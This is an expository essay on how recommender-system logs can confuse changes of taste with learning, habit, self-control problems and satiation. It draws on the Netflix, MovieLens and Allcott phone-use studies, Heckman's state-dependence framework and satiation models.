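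Measuring change would require showing users randomly chosen videos from the same pool in at least two periods. Even then, a higher response rate in the second period could come from a change in beliefs, habits or the setting rather than in taste. The rest of the feed also remains personalized, so a random cooking video might do better in the second period only because the videos around it had become duller.

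Random recommendations are also worse, so platforms have a reason to limit them. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose using the randomness that many systems already contain. For each recommendation, the platform would also record one item it could have shown but did not, and how likely the system was to choose that item compared with the one it showed.

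Suppose the system had a 75% chance of showing a user a baking video and a 25% chance of showing a grilling video. The user's tastes may explain why these two videos were the options and why baking was more likely, but only chance decided which one appeared. Researchers can combine many such cases, giving more weight to the less likely outcomes, to estimate the average effect of showing baking instead of grilling. They don't need to know every user trait that influenced the system.

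The result is the effect of baking videos as the system serves them. If its baking videos also tend to be shorter, the estimate includes the effect of their length. Athey and colleagues say that this kind of logging would take recommenders fairly few resources, but not all platforms do it now.

### What Netflix could separate

In Zielnicki and colleagues' model of Netflix viewing, recommending a title adds a bonus to its value. The model has separate bonuses for the large banner at the top of the home page, the top 25 positions and the top 100. They estimated it on data from about two million US users over 35 days in early 2025.

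To separate these bonuses from the user's existing interest in a title, the researchers compared users about whom the recommender had similar information, and relied on random exploration to vary what those users were recommended. This works only if nothing else that affects viewing influenced who got which recommendation.

The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix recommended more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from outside it. They then looked at whether people who watched less of the demoted titles watched other titles instead or spent less time on Netflix. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts, which suggests that it captures the effect of recommendations fairly well.

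They then compared the chance that a user watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They divided the gap into three parts:

- **Selection** (51.3%): the people who get the recommendation were already more likely than average to watch the title.
- **Exposure** (6.8%): recommending a title to anyone makes them more likely to watch it.
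- **Targeting** (41.9%): the recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses than on the average user.

A recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching, even though the exposure share looks small. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000, exposure raises it to 3 in 1,000. The people who actually get the recommendation would then have a chance of about 30 in 1,000, based on the percentages above.

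The targeting share depends partly on how the model works. The bonus for a given title and position is the same for every user, but it raises the probability of watching more for users who are already fairly likely to watch. For example, adding 1 to a title's value raises a 1% chance to about 2.7%, and a 10% chance to about 23%. The model does not otherwise allow some users to be more responsive to recommendations than others. The bonus also combines the effect of noticing a title with the effect of learning something about it from the recommendation.

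The model can also estimate what would happen if Netflix changed its recommender but its users stayed the same. Engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 4% if Netflix used a standard method from about ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. A log recorded after such a change would show people watching less Netflix, although their interest in the titles had not changed. The true losses might be larger, because the model assumes that people would keep trusting the recommendations after they got worse.

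The model's taste term still mixes long-standing tastes with the effects of past viewing. Random exploration could in principle separate the two. If Netflix recommends a sports documentary to some users by chance, the researchers can check whether those users go on to watch more sports than similar users who did not get the recommendation. The researchers use this random variation to estimate how past viewing affects later choices, but they do not split the taste term into its two parts. The 51.3% they attribute to selection may therefore include interest that earlier recommendations helped create.

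## Learning about items without a change of taste

In the Netflix model, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title, and part of that bonus comes from what the user learns from the recommendation. Learning here means a change in what a person believes about items, or about their own reaction to them, while their tastes stay the same. The new belief may be false, and someone may have planted it on purpose.

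### How a recommendation can flip a choice

Suppose a viewer expects to enjoy a film at 3.0 on a five-point scale, and she watches only films that she expects to enjoy at 3.5 or more. She skips this one. Then a service she trusts recommends it, with a predicted rating of 4.5. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. If her uncertainty and the errors in the prediction both follow bell curves, the rule gives

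new expectation = old expectation + w × (signal − old expectation)

w = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of signal)

The signal is the predicted rating, and a larger variance means more uncertainty. If her belief and the signal are equally uncertain, w is 0.5 and her new expectation is 3.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. She now watches the film, although she values that kind of film the same as before. The sleep-reminder study used a rule of the same form, but for what a platform learns about its users rather than what a user learns about a film.

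If she had been surer of her first opinion, with a variance a quarter of the signal's, w would have been 0.2. Her expectation would have risen only to 3.3, and she would still have skipped the film. She would also have skipped it if she had started at 1.5 with w at 0.5, because her expectation would have reached only 3.0. Her belief would then have moved by 1.5, twice as far as in the first example, but the log would have contained no sign of the change.

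How much weight a signal deserves also depends on whose tastes it reflects. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants' earnings depended on how well products suited them. When everyone had the same tastes, ratings raised earnings by improving the matches. When tastes differed, overall ratings did not change average earnings, but they shifted earnings toward whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favor. On a real platform, people with unusual tastes might similarly follow ratings toward items that suit the majority, so that their behavior became more like everyone else's without any change in their tastes.

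### The MovieLens experiment

To measure how much of a recommendation's effect comes from learning about an item, researchers need to separate out the effect of noticing it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues did this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), using MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but does not show them.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the site's highest predicted ratings. They went down this list three films at a time, randomly assigning one film to a recommendation group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a control group. The three groups therefore had 250 films each, with about the same predicted ratings.

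When a user visited, a survey asked about ten films, showing only the title and poster. Users gave the rating they expected to give each film they had not seen and said how sure they were. The home page then showed eight "top picks", all from the recommendation group. The survey covered films from both the recommendation and exposure-only groups, so it could bring a film to a user's attention without suggesting that the site recommended it. It asked about some films again on the next visit, which let the researchers compare beliefs before and after a recommendation.

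The study ran from the end of March to the end of October 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. The table gives the share of films users watched, by two measures. It covers films that the survey asked about or the site recommended, and the films matched to them.

| Group | Stricter measure | Ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommended | 3.2% | 3.6% |

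By the stricter measure, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8. The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as a rise over the control group, which would put the recommended films at 3.0%, but in the regression results they come on top of the effect of exposure.

The split between exposure and recommendation depends heavily on how viewing is measured. MovieLens cannot observe viewing, so the researchers relied on users' reports. The simpler measure counts a film as watched once the user rates it. The stricter one also requires that the user had earlier marked the film as unseen or gave an approximate viewing date within the study. Under the simpler measure, the two effects are nearly equal, with exposure adding 1.1 points and recommendation 1.3. The stricter measure is probably more reliable, because the survey may have prompted people to rate films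 they had seen years ago. Counting those films would exaggerate the effect of exposure.

Even then, we can't attribute all of the 1.8 points to learning. A recommended film appeared on the home page, possibly on several visits, and may also have appeared in the survey. Some of the extra viewing may have come from users seeing the film listed more often.

These figures are from the 2022 version of the study. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version, also concludes in its abstract that information had a stronger influence than exposure, and adds that this was particularly true of less experienced consumers.

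### What beliefs add to a log

Two people may skip the same horror film, one because she doesn't know whether it is good and the other because he knows he dislikes horror. Their logs look the same. If researchers ask how they would rate it, she might predict a 3 and say she is very unsure, while he might predict a 1.5 and say he is certain. A good review could easily change her mind, but probably not his.

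In the experiment, these answers helped predict what people watched. Among the exposure-only films, users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each additional star they expected to give it. They were about 3 points less likely to watch the films they were least certain about than those they were most certain about. On average, the expected ratings matched the ratings people gave after watching, and the errors were larger when people had said they were unsure.

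The evidence that recommendations changed these beliefs is weaker. On average, Aridor and colleagues found no detectable effect on either uncertainty or the gap between the user's expected rating and the site's prediction. Recommendations did reduce both slightly when the user had been very unsure. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that the gap narrowed by about a twentieth of a star. Some of that narrowing might just be people repeating the predicted rating they had seen on the home page.

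If one extra star goes with only 1 point more viewing, a twentieth of a star can't explain much of a 1.8-point rise. But the second survey could only cover films the user still hadn't watched. Users who were fully persuaded by a recommendation might have already watched the film, so the survey probably missed the largest changes in belief.

Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page, which included its trailer, synopsis and cast, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. Exposure alone had no effect. Beliefs changed more when people had looked up the details, so some of the learning seems to come from what people look up after a recommendation.

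The same group later released a larger set of answers, collected between March 2023 and May 2024 and described in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024). Each user saw a row on the home page with questions about eight films: three drawn at random from a pool weighted toward popular films, four from the user's top 100 recommendations, and one recent release. The dataset also records when a user saw a question but did not answer it, so researchers can study how those who answer differ from those who don't. The site's recommendations continued as usual, so their effect is harder to measure than in the experiment.

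Belief data alone do not distinguish learning from a change of taste. If someone's expected rating for a horror film rises from 2 to 4, they may have heard good things about it or come to like horror.

### Discovering one's own tastes

People can also be wrong about their own tastes. Someone who has never tried stand-up comedy may expect to dislike it, love the first show they see, and watch it every week from then on. If they would have loved it just as much a year earlier, their taste did not change and they only learned what it was.

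It would be natural to assume that people discover their tastes as long as they keep trying things. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it*, use a mathematical model to show why this can fail. Each good, or each feature of a good, has a fixed value to the consumer, who does not know it. She experiences goods in bundles, such as a playlist or a film with several features, and her enjoyment of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts plus some random variation. She then updates her estimate of each value:

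new estimate = old estimate + ω × (actual enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

The number ω varies by good, and it depends on what is in the bundle and which goods she has had together before.

Suppose a viewer thinks singing in a film is worth 3 to her and jokes are worth 1, when singing is actually worth 1 and jokes are worth 3. She expects a musical comedy with equal amounts of both to be worth 4, and on average it is. Her two mistakes cancel out, so even a hundred such films give her no reason to correct them. Then she watches a stand-up special that she expects to be worth 1, and it turns out to be worth 3. She raises her estimate for jokes and, because she already knows roughly what the two are worth together, lowers her estimate for singing. If she now gives up musicals for stand-up, the log will look as though her tastes have reversed.

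A bundle can even make a mistake worse. If the next musical comedy has somewhat more jokes than usual, she will enjoy it more than she expected. She can't tell which part caused the extra enjoyment, so she may also raise her estimate for singing, which was already too high.

In this model people learn fastest by trying each good alone, equally often. With n goods and t experiences, each good gets t/n trials, and the expected squared error for each is

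σ² × n / t

where σ² is the variance of the random part of her enjoyment. With 10 goods, 100 experiences and a variance of 1, the figure is 0.1. Bundles of the same overall size, in the model's sense, can only raise the average error.

A provider could therefore slow a consumer's learning through its choice of bundles. If it knew her true tastes and her mistakes, it could offer only bundles in which the mistakes cancel, and go on selling her things she overrates. A real platform is unlikely to know that much, but it could still slow her learning by repeating the combinations that dominate her past consumption, which teach her little because she already knows roughly what they are worth as a whole. A recommender that favored familiar combinations just because they get clicks would have the same effect unintentionally. To speed up learning, the provider would break up the usual combinations,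 as the stand-up special did.

The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can show that discovery would look like a change of taste, but not how often that happens. It also assumes that consumers remember everything they have tried and do the statistics correctly. Della Lena and colleagues point out that such learning can produce the shifting, inconsistent judgments that psychologists often treat as evidence that people construct preferences when asked. In their model, people have definite tastes throughout but are still learning what those tastes are.

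GroupLens (2014), the research lab that runs MovieLens, reported that the site's users watched a narrower range of films over time, and called this the natural state of developing preferences. This fits users discovering what they like, who would be expected to try many kinds of film first and then settle on a few. But users whose tastes were narrowing would show the same pattern. The range narrowed less for users who took recommendations, though they may have been more adventurous to begin with.

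### Expertise and the trained palate

Experience can also change how well people perceive what they consume. In *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013), Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec studied about fifteen million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. They built a recommender that estimated each user's level of experience as well as their tastes, and found that this improved its recommendations. They wrote that people's tastes change as they consume more products.

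Reviews alone don't establish that a person's taste has changed. A hypothetical beer drinker might rate a bitter ale 2 out of 5 and, five years later, rate the same ale 4.5. She may have come to enjoy bitterness. She may instead have learned to notice flavors that the bitterness used to hide, or learned that other enthusiasts admire the brewery.

A blind tasting would help. A researcher could pour her the ale in an unmarked glass at the start and again after five years. She wouldn't know which ale it was, so its reputation couldn't explain a higher rating the second time. The researcher could also give her three glasses, two with the same ale, and ask her to find the odd one out. If she can now tell apart ales she used to confuse, she has gained a skill. If she is no better at this but likes the bitter ale more, a new taste is the more likely explanation.

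The tasting tests could show that her perception had improved, but not whether she had cared about such flavors all along. The jazz listener's case left the same question open.

### What learning predicts

If the user who went from 6 cooking videos a day to 24 had learned that such videos were better than they had assumed, their beliefs about the cooks they knew least should have changed most. In the MovieLens data, people's beliefs did change more when they had been unsure, but recommendations raised viewing more when they had been sure. For a film that a user expected to rate at 4, the estimates imply that a recommendation added about 3 points of viewing if the user was completely certain and about half a point if the user was as uncertain as possible. Perhaps many recommendations reminded people of films they already meant to watch, or perhaps people avoid films they are unsure about,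 even after a recommendation has made them somewhat less unsure.

Learning about one item should also change what a person expects from similar items. Someone who enjoys one bread-baking video has reason to expect more from the next. On MovieLens, Aridor and colleagues found some evidence that watching a film made people less uncertain about similar films, but no such effect from recommendations. A new taste for baking would also increase interest in similar videos, so this pattern alone can't distinguish learning from a change of taste. Items the person already knows well are more informative. A stronger taste for baking should make even a familiar baking video more enjoyable, whereas discovering a good new baker gives the person no reason to enjoy that video more.

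Finally, the effect of learning should persist after the recommendations stop. The user would still believe that the cooking videos were good, and should keep watching them at the higher rate when they come up, unless the user forgets or something, such as a few dull videos, corrects the belief. An overly pessimistic belief may last longer, because someone who expects to dislike cooking videos skips them and never finds out otherwise.

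## Habit and self-control

A user may keep watching cooking videos because they have learned that the videos are good, or just because they have already watched so many. Economists and psychologists both call the second case habit, but they mean different things by it.

Economists say a person has a habit if past use raises the value of using something now, so someone who spent hours on an app last week gets more out of an extra minute this week. Psychologists define a habit as a link in memory between a cue and an action, as when someone sits down on the bus and opens the app before deciding whether they want to watch anything. In the definition from *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007), the context triggers the action directly, without a goal in between.

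### Acting after the reward has gone

Psychologists took their usual test for habit from experiments on rats, which Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) describe in *Habits a repeat performance*. A rat that has only recently learned to press a bar for food stops pressing if researchers spoil the food, for instance by pairing it with a toxin. A rat that has pressed the bar many times keeps pressing about as much as before. The food is no longer worth having, so the bar itself seems to trigger the pressing.

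*Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) reviews similar results with people. In one study, moviegoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than those with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. But when people with a strong habit watched music videos in a campus meeting room, they ate little of the stale popcorn, apparently because the cinema had been the cue. Other researchers trained people at length to choose a food whenever they saw a certain picture, then let them eat as much of it as they liked. The participants kept choosing the food even when they no longer wanted any.

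The evidence from people is less consistent. Some laboratory experiments have failed to find this insensitivity to reward, as Anderson and Wood (2023) acknowledge in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*. One explanation they offer is that people in a laboratory feel they should act on their current goals, whereas people fall back on habits when they are stressed, tired or short of time. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) note that some researchers think specific goals drive all human action, which would rule out habit in the psychologist's sense.

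Anderson and Wood looked for habits in everyday social media use. They followed 121 Facebook users for a week, while assistants checked about every 15 minutes for new reactions to the users' posts. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a post that had drawn more positive reactions. People with strong habits did not, although they said they cared about other people's reactions at least as much. The researchers also examined a 2007 redesign of Facebook that made users' own posts and their friends' posts more prominent. Occasional posters posted more after the redesign, but it disrupted the posting of frequent users.

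These results fit the idea of cue-driven habits. However, nobody assigned the reactions at random, and someone who already posts every day has less room to post more often. The studies measured posting, which usually takes more thought than letting the next video play. Habit may affect watching more than posting, but these studies can't confirm that.

### Which habits could be changes of taste

Habit, in the psychologist's sense, is different from a change in taste. The moviegoers ate stale popcorn even though they had not come to like it. If the user who went from 6 cooking videos a day to 24 now opens them automatically whenever the kettle is on, the log records more viewing, but the user may value the videos no more than before.

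A habit in the economist's sense, where past use makes present use more valuable, might be a change of taste. It is one if months of watching have made cooking videos more worthwhile to this user, even with full knowledge of the videos. But the videos may also have become more valuable because the user has gained skill, like Stigler and Becker's music listener, or is halfway through a series that makes little sense to newcomers. Economists' models usually don't specify the reason, so evidence for such a habit doesn't establish a change of taste.

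### A model of habit and temptation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as a combination of habit and self-control problems. They represent habit by a habit stock, a running total of past use that decays over time:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

The number ρ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a larger ρ means past use fades more slowly. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and a person who has never used an app spends 100 minutes on it in one period and none after that. The stock is 30 in the next period, then 9, then 2.7. If the person instead spends 100 minutes on it every period, the stock levels off at about 43.

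The stock matters because it raises the value of using the app now. In each period, the value to the user is

value = (ξ − p)x + ζsx + φs − (b/2)x²

where x is the amount of use, s is the habit stock and p is the price of an hour, which is zero for a free app. The number ξ is what the first hour would be worth to someone with no habit, and b is how fast further hours lose value. Past use adds ζs to the value of each hour now. It may also do the person good or harm directly, whatever they do now, and φs stands for that.

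Self-control problems enter separately. When the moment comes, the person acts as if each hour were worth an extra amount γ, which they would not have counted when planning ahead. A person who gives no thought to the future therefore chooses

x = (ξ − p + ζs + γ) / b

Someone with a large ζ and no γ has a strong habit but uses the app exactly as much as they planned. Someone with a large γ and no ζ uses it more than they planned every day, but how much they use it one day doesn't affect how much they use it the next.

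The theory of "rational" addiction that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 is a special case of this model. In their version, people face no temptation and fully allow for the effect of today's use on tomorrow's wants. Such people would cut back before a price rise they knew was coming, because a smaller habit would make the higher price easier to live with. Allcott and colleagues also allow for people who know that habits form but choose as if they were not paying attention to this.

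### Paying people to use their phones less

To measure these effects, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. The participants installed an app that recorded which program was on their screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

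The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants money to cut this time for three weeks. They offered $50 for each hour a person took off their daily average, or $2.50 per hour of reduced use, up to a total of $150. They announced the offer three weeks in advance to see whether people would start cutting back early. The table compares the paid group's daily use with that of people who got no such offer.

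| Three-week period | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payment | −5 minutes |
| During payment | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks after payment | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The drop during payment was 39%. About a third of the effect remained in the first three weeks after the payments ended, and about a fifth in the next three.

Allcott and colleagues estimated the habit from these last three rows. Write λ for the amount that each extra minute of stock adds to use. The payment period lowered the stock for the following period by ρ × 56, so

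19 = λ × ρ × 56

The stock in the last period was lower for two reasons. A little of the payment period's effect was left, and people had also used the apps less in the weeks between:

12 = λ × (ρ × 19 + ρ² × 56)

Solving the two equations gives a ρ of about 0.3 and a λ of about 1.15. With two equations and two unknowns, the model reproduces both numbers exactly, so the fit is not evidence that habits decay in this way. Testing that would take a longer follow-up.

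Because the researchers chose the paid group at random, the lasting drop can't be due to differences between the people in the two groups. But the habit stock includes anything that carried over. Some people may have learned that they didn't miss Facebook. Others may have taken up running or unfollowed a few accounts. The feeds could also have adapted, as Luo and colleagues think the Chinese video platform's feeds did after its sleep reminders.

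People seem to have understood that the effect would last, since their predictions of their later use implied about as much persistence as there was. Yet they hardly prepared for the payment. Most of the 5-minute drop in the three weeks before it began came in the first half of that period, whereas people who were planning ahead should have cut back most just before the payments started. In the second half, the drop was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

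### Letting people limit themselves

The researchers separately gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. The tool reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of the group still had limits strict enough to restrict their use, though nobody paid them to set any. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

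A person with no self-control problem would have little reason to set such limits, so Allcott and colleagues used them to estimate temptation (γ). The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. An incentive of $2.50 an hour had reduced it by 56 minutes, so they estimated γ at about $1.09 an hour.

They then asked how much less people would use the apps in the long run if temptation disappeared. Habit makes the answer larger than 24 minutes, because less use today also means a smaller stock and less use tomorrow. On their estimates, a lasting change of one minute in daily use eventually changes the stock by 0.43 minutes, and this changes use by another 0.49 minutes (1.15 × 0.43). That change feeds back again, and the total comes to

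24 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the 153 minutes, so the model attributes 31% of use to self-control problems, with habit making them worse.

About half of that figure comes from the model's feedback rather than from anything the researchers observed. If the feedback worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. However, they also assumed that the limits removed all temptation. If the limits removed only part of it, the true share would be higher, and most of their alternative estimates were higher.

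Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, returned to the experiment in a policy brief that June, after a jury had found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms. They list several limits on what it can show:

- It took place early in the pandemic, when screen time was unusually high, although people's feelings about their phone use were not very different from the year before.
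- Short videos have become far more popular since then, and may be among the most engaging features of social media.
- The participants were not representative of US adults. Adjusting for known differences raised the estimated effect of self-control problems.
- The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal. Simply offering the tool would probably have done less.
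- The average participant was 34 and none were under 18, although much of the public debate is about children.

The experiment also measured time on whole apps, so it can't show whether people form habits for particular kinds of content, such as cooking videos.

According to the brief, habit alone does not necessarily make anyone worse off, since it may reflect learning or an investment that benefits the user. Someone who spends months getting to know an online chess community will probably use the site more and enjoy it more. Habit does harm when it adds to use the person would rather have avoided. By the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

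Psychologists usually define addiction more narrowly, by symptoms such as cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Anderson and Wood later surveyed 1,204 US adults about Instagram and concluded that most excessive use comes from habit rather than addiction, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. This is consistent with the 31% figure, since people can use an app more than they planned without having those symptoms.

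### Habit or different kinds of people

Most recommender logs contain no random payments. If a log shows that people who opened an app today are more likely to open it tomorrow, the pattern may come from habit or from lasting differences between people. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes these explanations. If opening the app today changes the chance of opening it tomorrow, there is true state dependence. The dependence is spurious if some people are simply more likely to open the app on any day, because today's behavior then only helps to identify those people.

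In a hypothetical group of 2,000 users who never change, half are regulars, who have an 80% chance of opening the app each day, and half are occasional users, who have a 20% chance. These chances don't depend on what the users did the day before.

| | Opened today | Did not open today |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 800 | 200 |
| Occasional users | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, open it tomorrow | 680 (68%) | 320 (32%) |

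Opening the app today seems to more than double the chance of opening it tomorrow, although nobody has a habit. The pattern also seems to strengthen with repetition. Among people who open the app two days in a row, 76% open it on the third, because a larger share of them are regulars.

The apparent effect of the previous day's use disappears when we look only at the regulars, who open the app 80% of the time whether or not they opened it the day before. Researchers usually can't sort users this way, so Heckman recommends following each person over time and allowing each their own underlying rate. Researchers can then test whether a person who has opened the app is more likely than usual for that person to open it again.

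Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for the event happening. In the spurious case, people have different urns whose contents never change. In the true case, everyone starts with the same urn, and each red ball drawn adds more red balls. In a harder case, a few balls are swapped at random over time, whatever the person draws. For example, a student might use an app a lot during a free month and very little before exams. The student's record would contain long runs of use, but no day's use would have caused the next. Giving each person a fixed rate does not solve this problem, because the rate changes.

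Heckman applied a model that allows for all of these cases to married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, past work made later work more likely, even after he accounted for lasting and gradually changing differences between the women. Methods that accounted for these differences poorly greatly exaggerated the effect.

Records that begin partway through a user's history cause another problem. A log might start when a user has had the app for three years, and their behavior just before then already reflects both their tastes and any habit. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with simulations and shopping records in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*. They found that common simple ways of handling it can misstate the effect of past choices by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even when the records are fairly long.

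### Why people buy the same brand again

Suppose a household usually buys one brand of orange juice, tries another during a sale, and keeps buying the new brand after the sale ends. Its old preference can't explain this, because a household that hadn't changed would have gone back to the old brand. The purchase itself seems to have affected what the household bought later.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied repeat buying of this kind among packaged consumer goods. They first tested whether it was spurious. People remained more likely to buy what they had bought before even when the model let preferences vary between them in flexible ways. Tastes that drift over time, like the student's free month, did not account for it either. They then compared three reasons why one purchase might lead to another:

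- **Search:** looking for alternatives takes effort, so the household sticks with what it knows. Putting the old brand on display by the entrance should then help to win the household back.
- **Learning:** the household has found out that the new brand is good. The effect of one more purchase should then shrink as the household gets to know all the brands.
- **Loyalty:** buying or consuming the brand has changed the household's preferences in its favor. This effect need not shrink with experience, and a display should do little to weaken it.

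The data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning, Dubé and colleagues concluded.

This is evidence that past choices can change later ones without changing what people know. It does not show that tastes changed, because "loyalty" in this sense could have several causes. The household may enjoy the new juice more than it used to, it may dislike switching, or someone may reach for the familiar carton without thinking, which psychologists would call a habit. Buying juice also differs from using a feed, because the shop does not rearrange its shelves for each customer after every purchase.

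### What habit predicts

If the user's rise from 6 cooking videos a day to 24 came from a habit stock, an interruption should gradually weaken the habit. If the app served no cooking videos for six weeks and then went back to serving 60 a day, the user's response rate should start below its earlier 40% and climb as the stock built up again. If the rise came from learning instead, the rate should be close to 40% from the first day back. But a taste that grew out of watching might also fade when the user stops watching, so gradual decay does not rule out a change of taste.

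A cue-driven habit should depend more on the setting than on how much the user has watched lately. It might survive a six-week break and return as soon as the user is back in the kitchen where they used to watch. It might also disappear at once if the app moved the cooking tab. A platform could test this by moving the tab for a random group of users while serving everyone the same videos. If the tab was still just as easy to find, people who valued the videos would soon find it, while those who had been tapping out of habit would watch less. The frequent Facebook users whose posting suffered after the 2007 redesign fit this prediction.

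Habit can also widen the gap between how much people use something and how much they say they want to. In the survey at the start of the phone experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Almost all the rest said they used them too much and, on average, wanted to cut back by 34%. In the economists' model, temptation creates this gap and habit only widens it, so a person with a strong habit and no temptation would report no gap. The answers may also depend on what people have heard about social media. Anderson and Wood's Instagram survey suggests that news reports about addiction may lead users to overestimate how addicted they are, according to Nature Asia (2025).

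People with strong habits may also fail to notice a gap between what they do and what they prefer. Wood and Rünger report that when people do something often, they tend to infer that they meant to do it. A user who automatically opens cooking videos 24 times a day might conclude that they love cooking.

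## Satiation and shifting context

Past viewing can also make the next video less appealing, an effect called satiation. Someone who has watched football clips every evening for a month may grow tired of them, skip them for a while, and then enjoy them as much as ever. A change of setting, such as a child being in the room, can change behavior too. In both cases the person's tastes stay the same, and the old behavior should return once the cause is gone.

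### A model of satiation

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, represent satiation as a running total of past viewing that decays over time. Without its random term, the model is

next day's satiation = γ × (today's satiation + today's viewing)

value = b − λ × satiation

Today's viewing is 1 if the person watches and 0 if not. The base level b is what the item is worth to someone who has not watched it recently, λ is the weight on satiation, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next day.

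Suppose b is 10, λ is 2 and γ is 0.5 for a person who watches football clips every day. The clips are worth 10 on the first day, 9 on the second and 8.5 on the third. Satiation levels off at 1, so the value settles at 8. If the person then takes three days off, satiation falls to 0.125, and the clips are worth 10 − 2 × 0.125 = 9.75 when the person returns. The base level b, the closest thing in the model to a taste, stays at 10 throughout.

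The first equation is the same as the one Allcott and colleagues used for the habit stock. But satiation subtracts from the value of present use instead of adding to it, so a satiated user should respond most on the first day back from a break, when a user with a habit would respond least. Satiation and habit can both affect the same user, and the log records only their net effect.

Being tired of one thing can also look like a new liking for another. Suppose the same person can also watch cooking videos, which have a base level of 8.8 and the same λ and γ, and each day picks whichever is worth more. They watch football on the first two days. On the third, football is down to 8.5, so they watch cooking. By the fourth, football has recovered to 9.25 and they go back to it. The pattern settles into two days of football and one of cooking, although this person's base level for football is always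 higher. Liu and colleagues prove that when all the items have the same numbers, a person does best by rotating through them.

### Satiation and the wish for variety

People may also switch because they like change for its own sake, which researchers call variety-seeking. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) models this in recipe choice with a count of consecutive repeats. Each repeat makes choosing the same recipe again less appealing, and the count resets to zero as soon as the person does something else. Satiation fades more slowly. After a long run of football and one day of cooking, a pure variety-seeker would value football at the full 10 again, whereas the satiated viewer above would value it at 9.

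Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, found evidence that some apparent variety-seeking is really satiation. In three experiments, people preferred a mix of items to repeating one they liked better, as long as they consumed the items without pause. When the pace slowed, the preference reversed. If people had wanted variety only for its own sake, the slower pace should have made less difference.

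Some people want something unfamiliar rather than a rest from the familiar. A break from football would not satisfy them, and they might never come back to it. But *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that novelty stops helping each user past a certain point, and that users with short histories tend to reach that point sooner.

Platform tests rarely distinguish these motives. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that when YouTube shifted some users' recommendations away from familiar content, their total watch time stayed level or rose slightly. Those users may have been a little tired of familiar content, or the less familiar videos may have been just as good.

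### Experiments on getting tired and recovering

How fast people recover from satiation varies widely. In one study that Redden (2015) reviews in *Desire over Time*, people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation, so a week was enough for them to recover. In another, people heard the chorus of a favorite song 20 times and had recovered little even three weeks later. Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine* describes a similar experiment in which people who recalled other songs they had heard during the three weeks regained more of their enjoyment.

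That result is hard to explain if satiation just decays with time. Redden argues that people partly construct satiation in the moment, from their sense of how much they have had. For instance, people enjoyed a beach photo less after a skewed answer scale made them think they had looked at it more than others had. Satiation also depends on what people count as "the same thing". People tired of jellybeans more slowly when the candies were labeled by flavor, such as cherry or lemon, than when they were all labeled simply as jellybeans. Someone who thinks of their feed as "football" might therefore tire of it faster than someone who thinks of it as goals, interviews and tactics.

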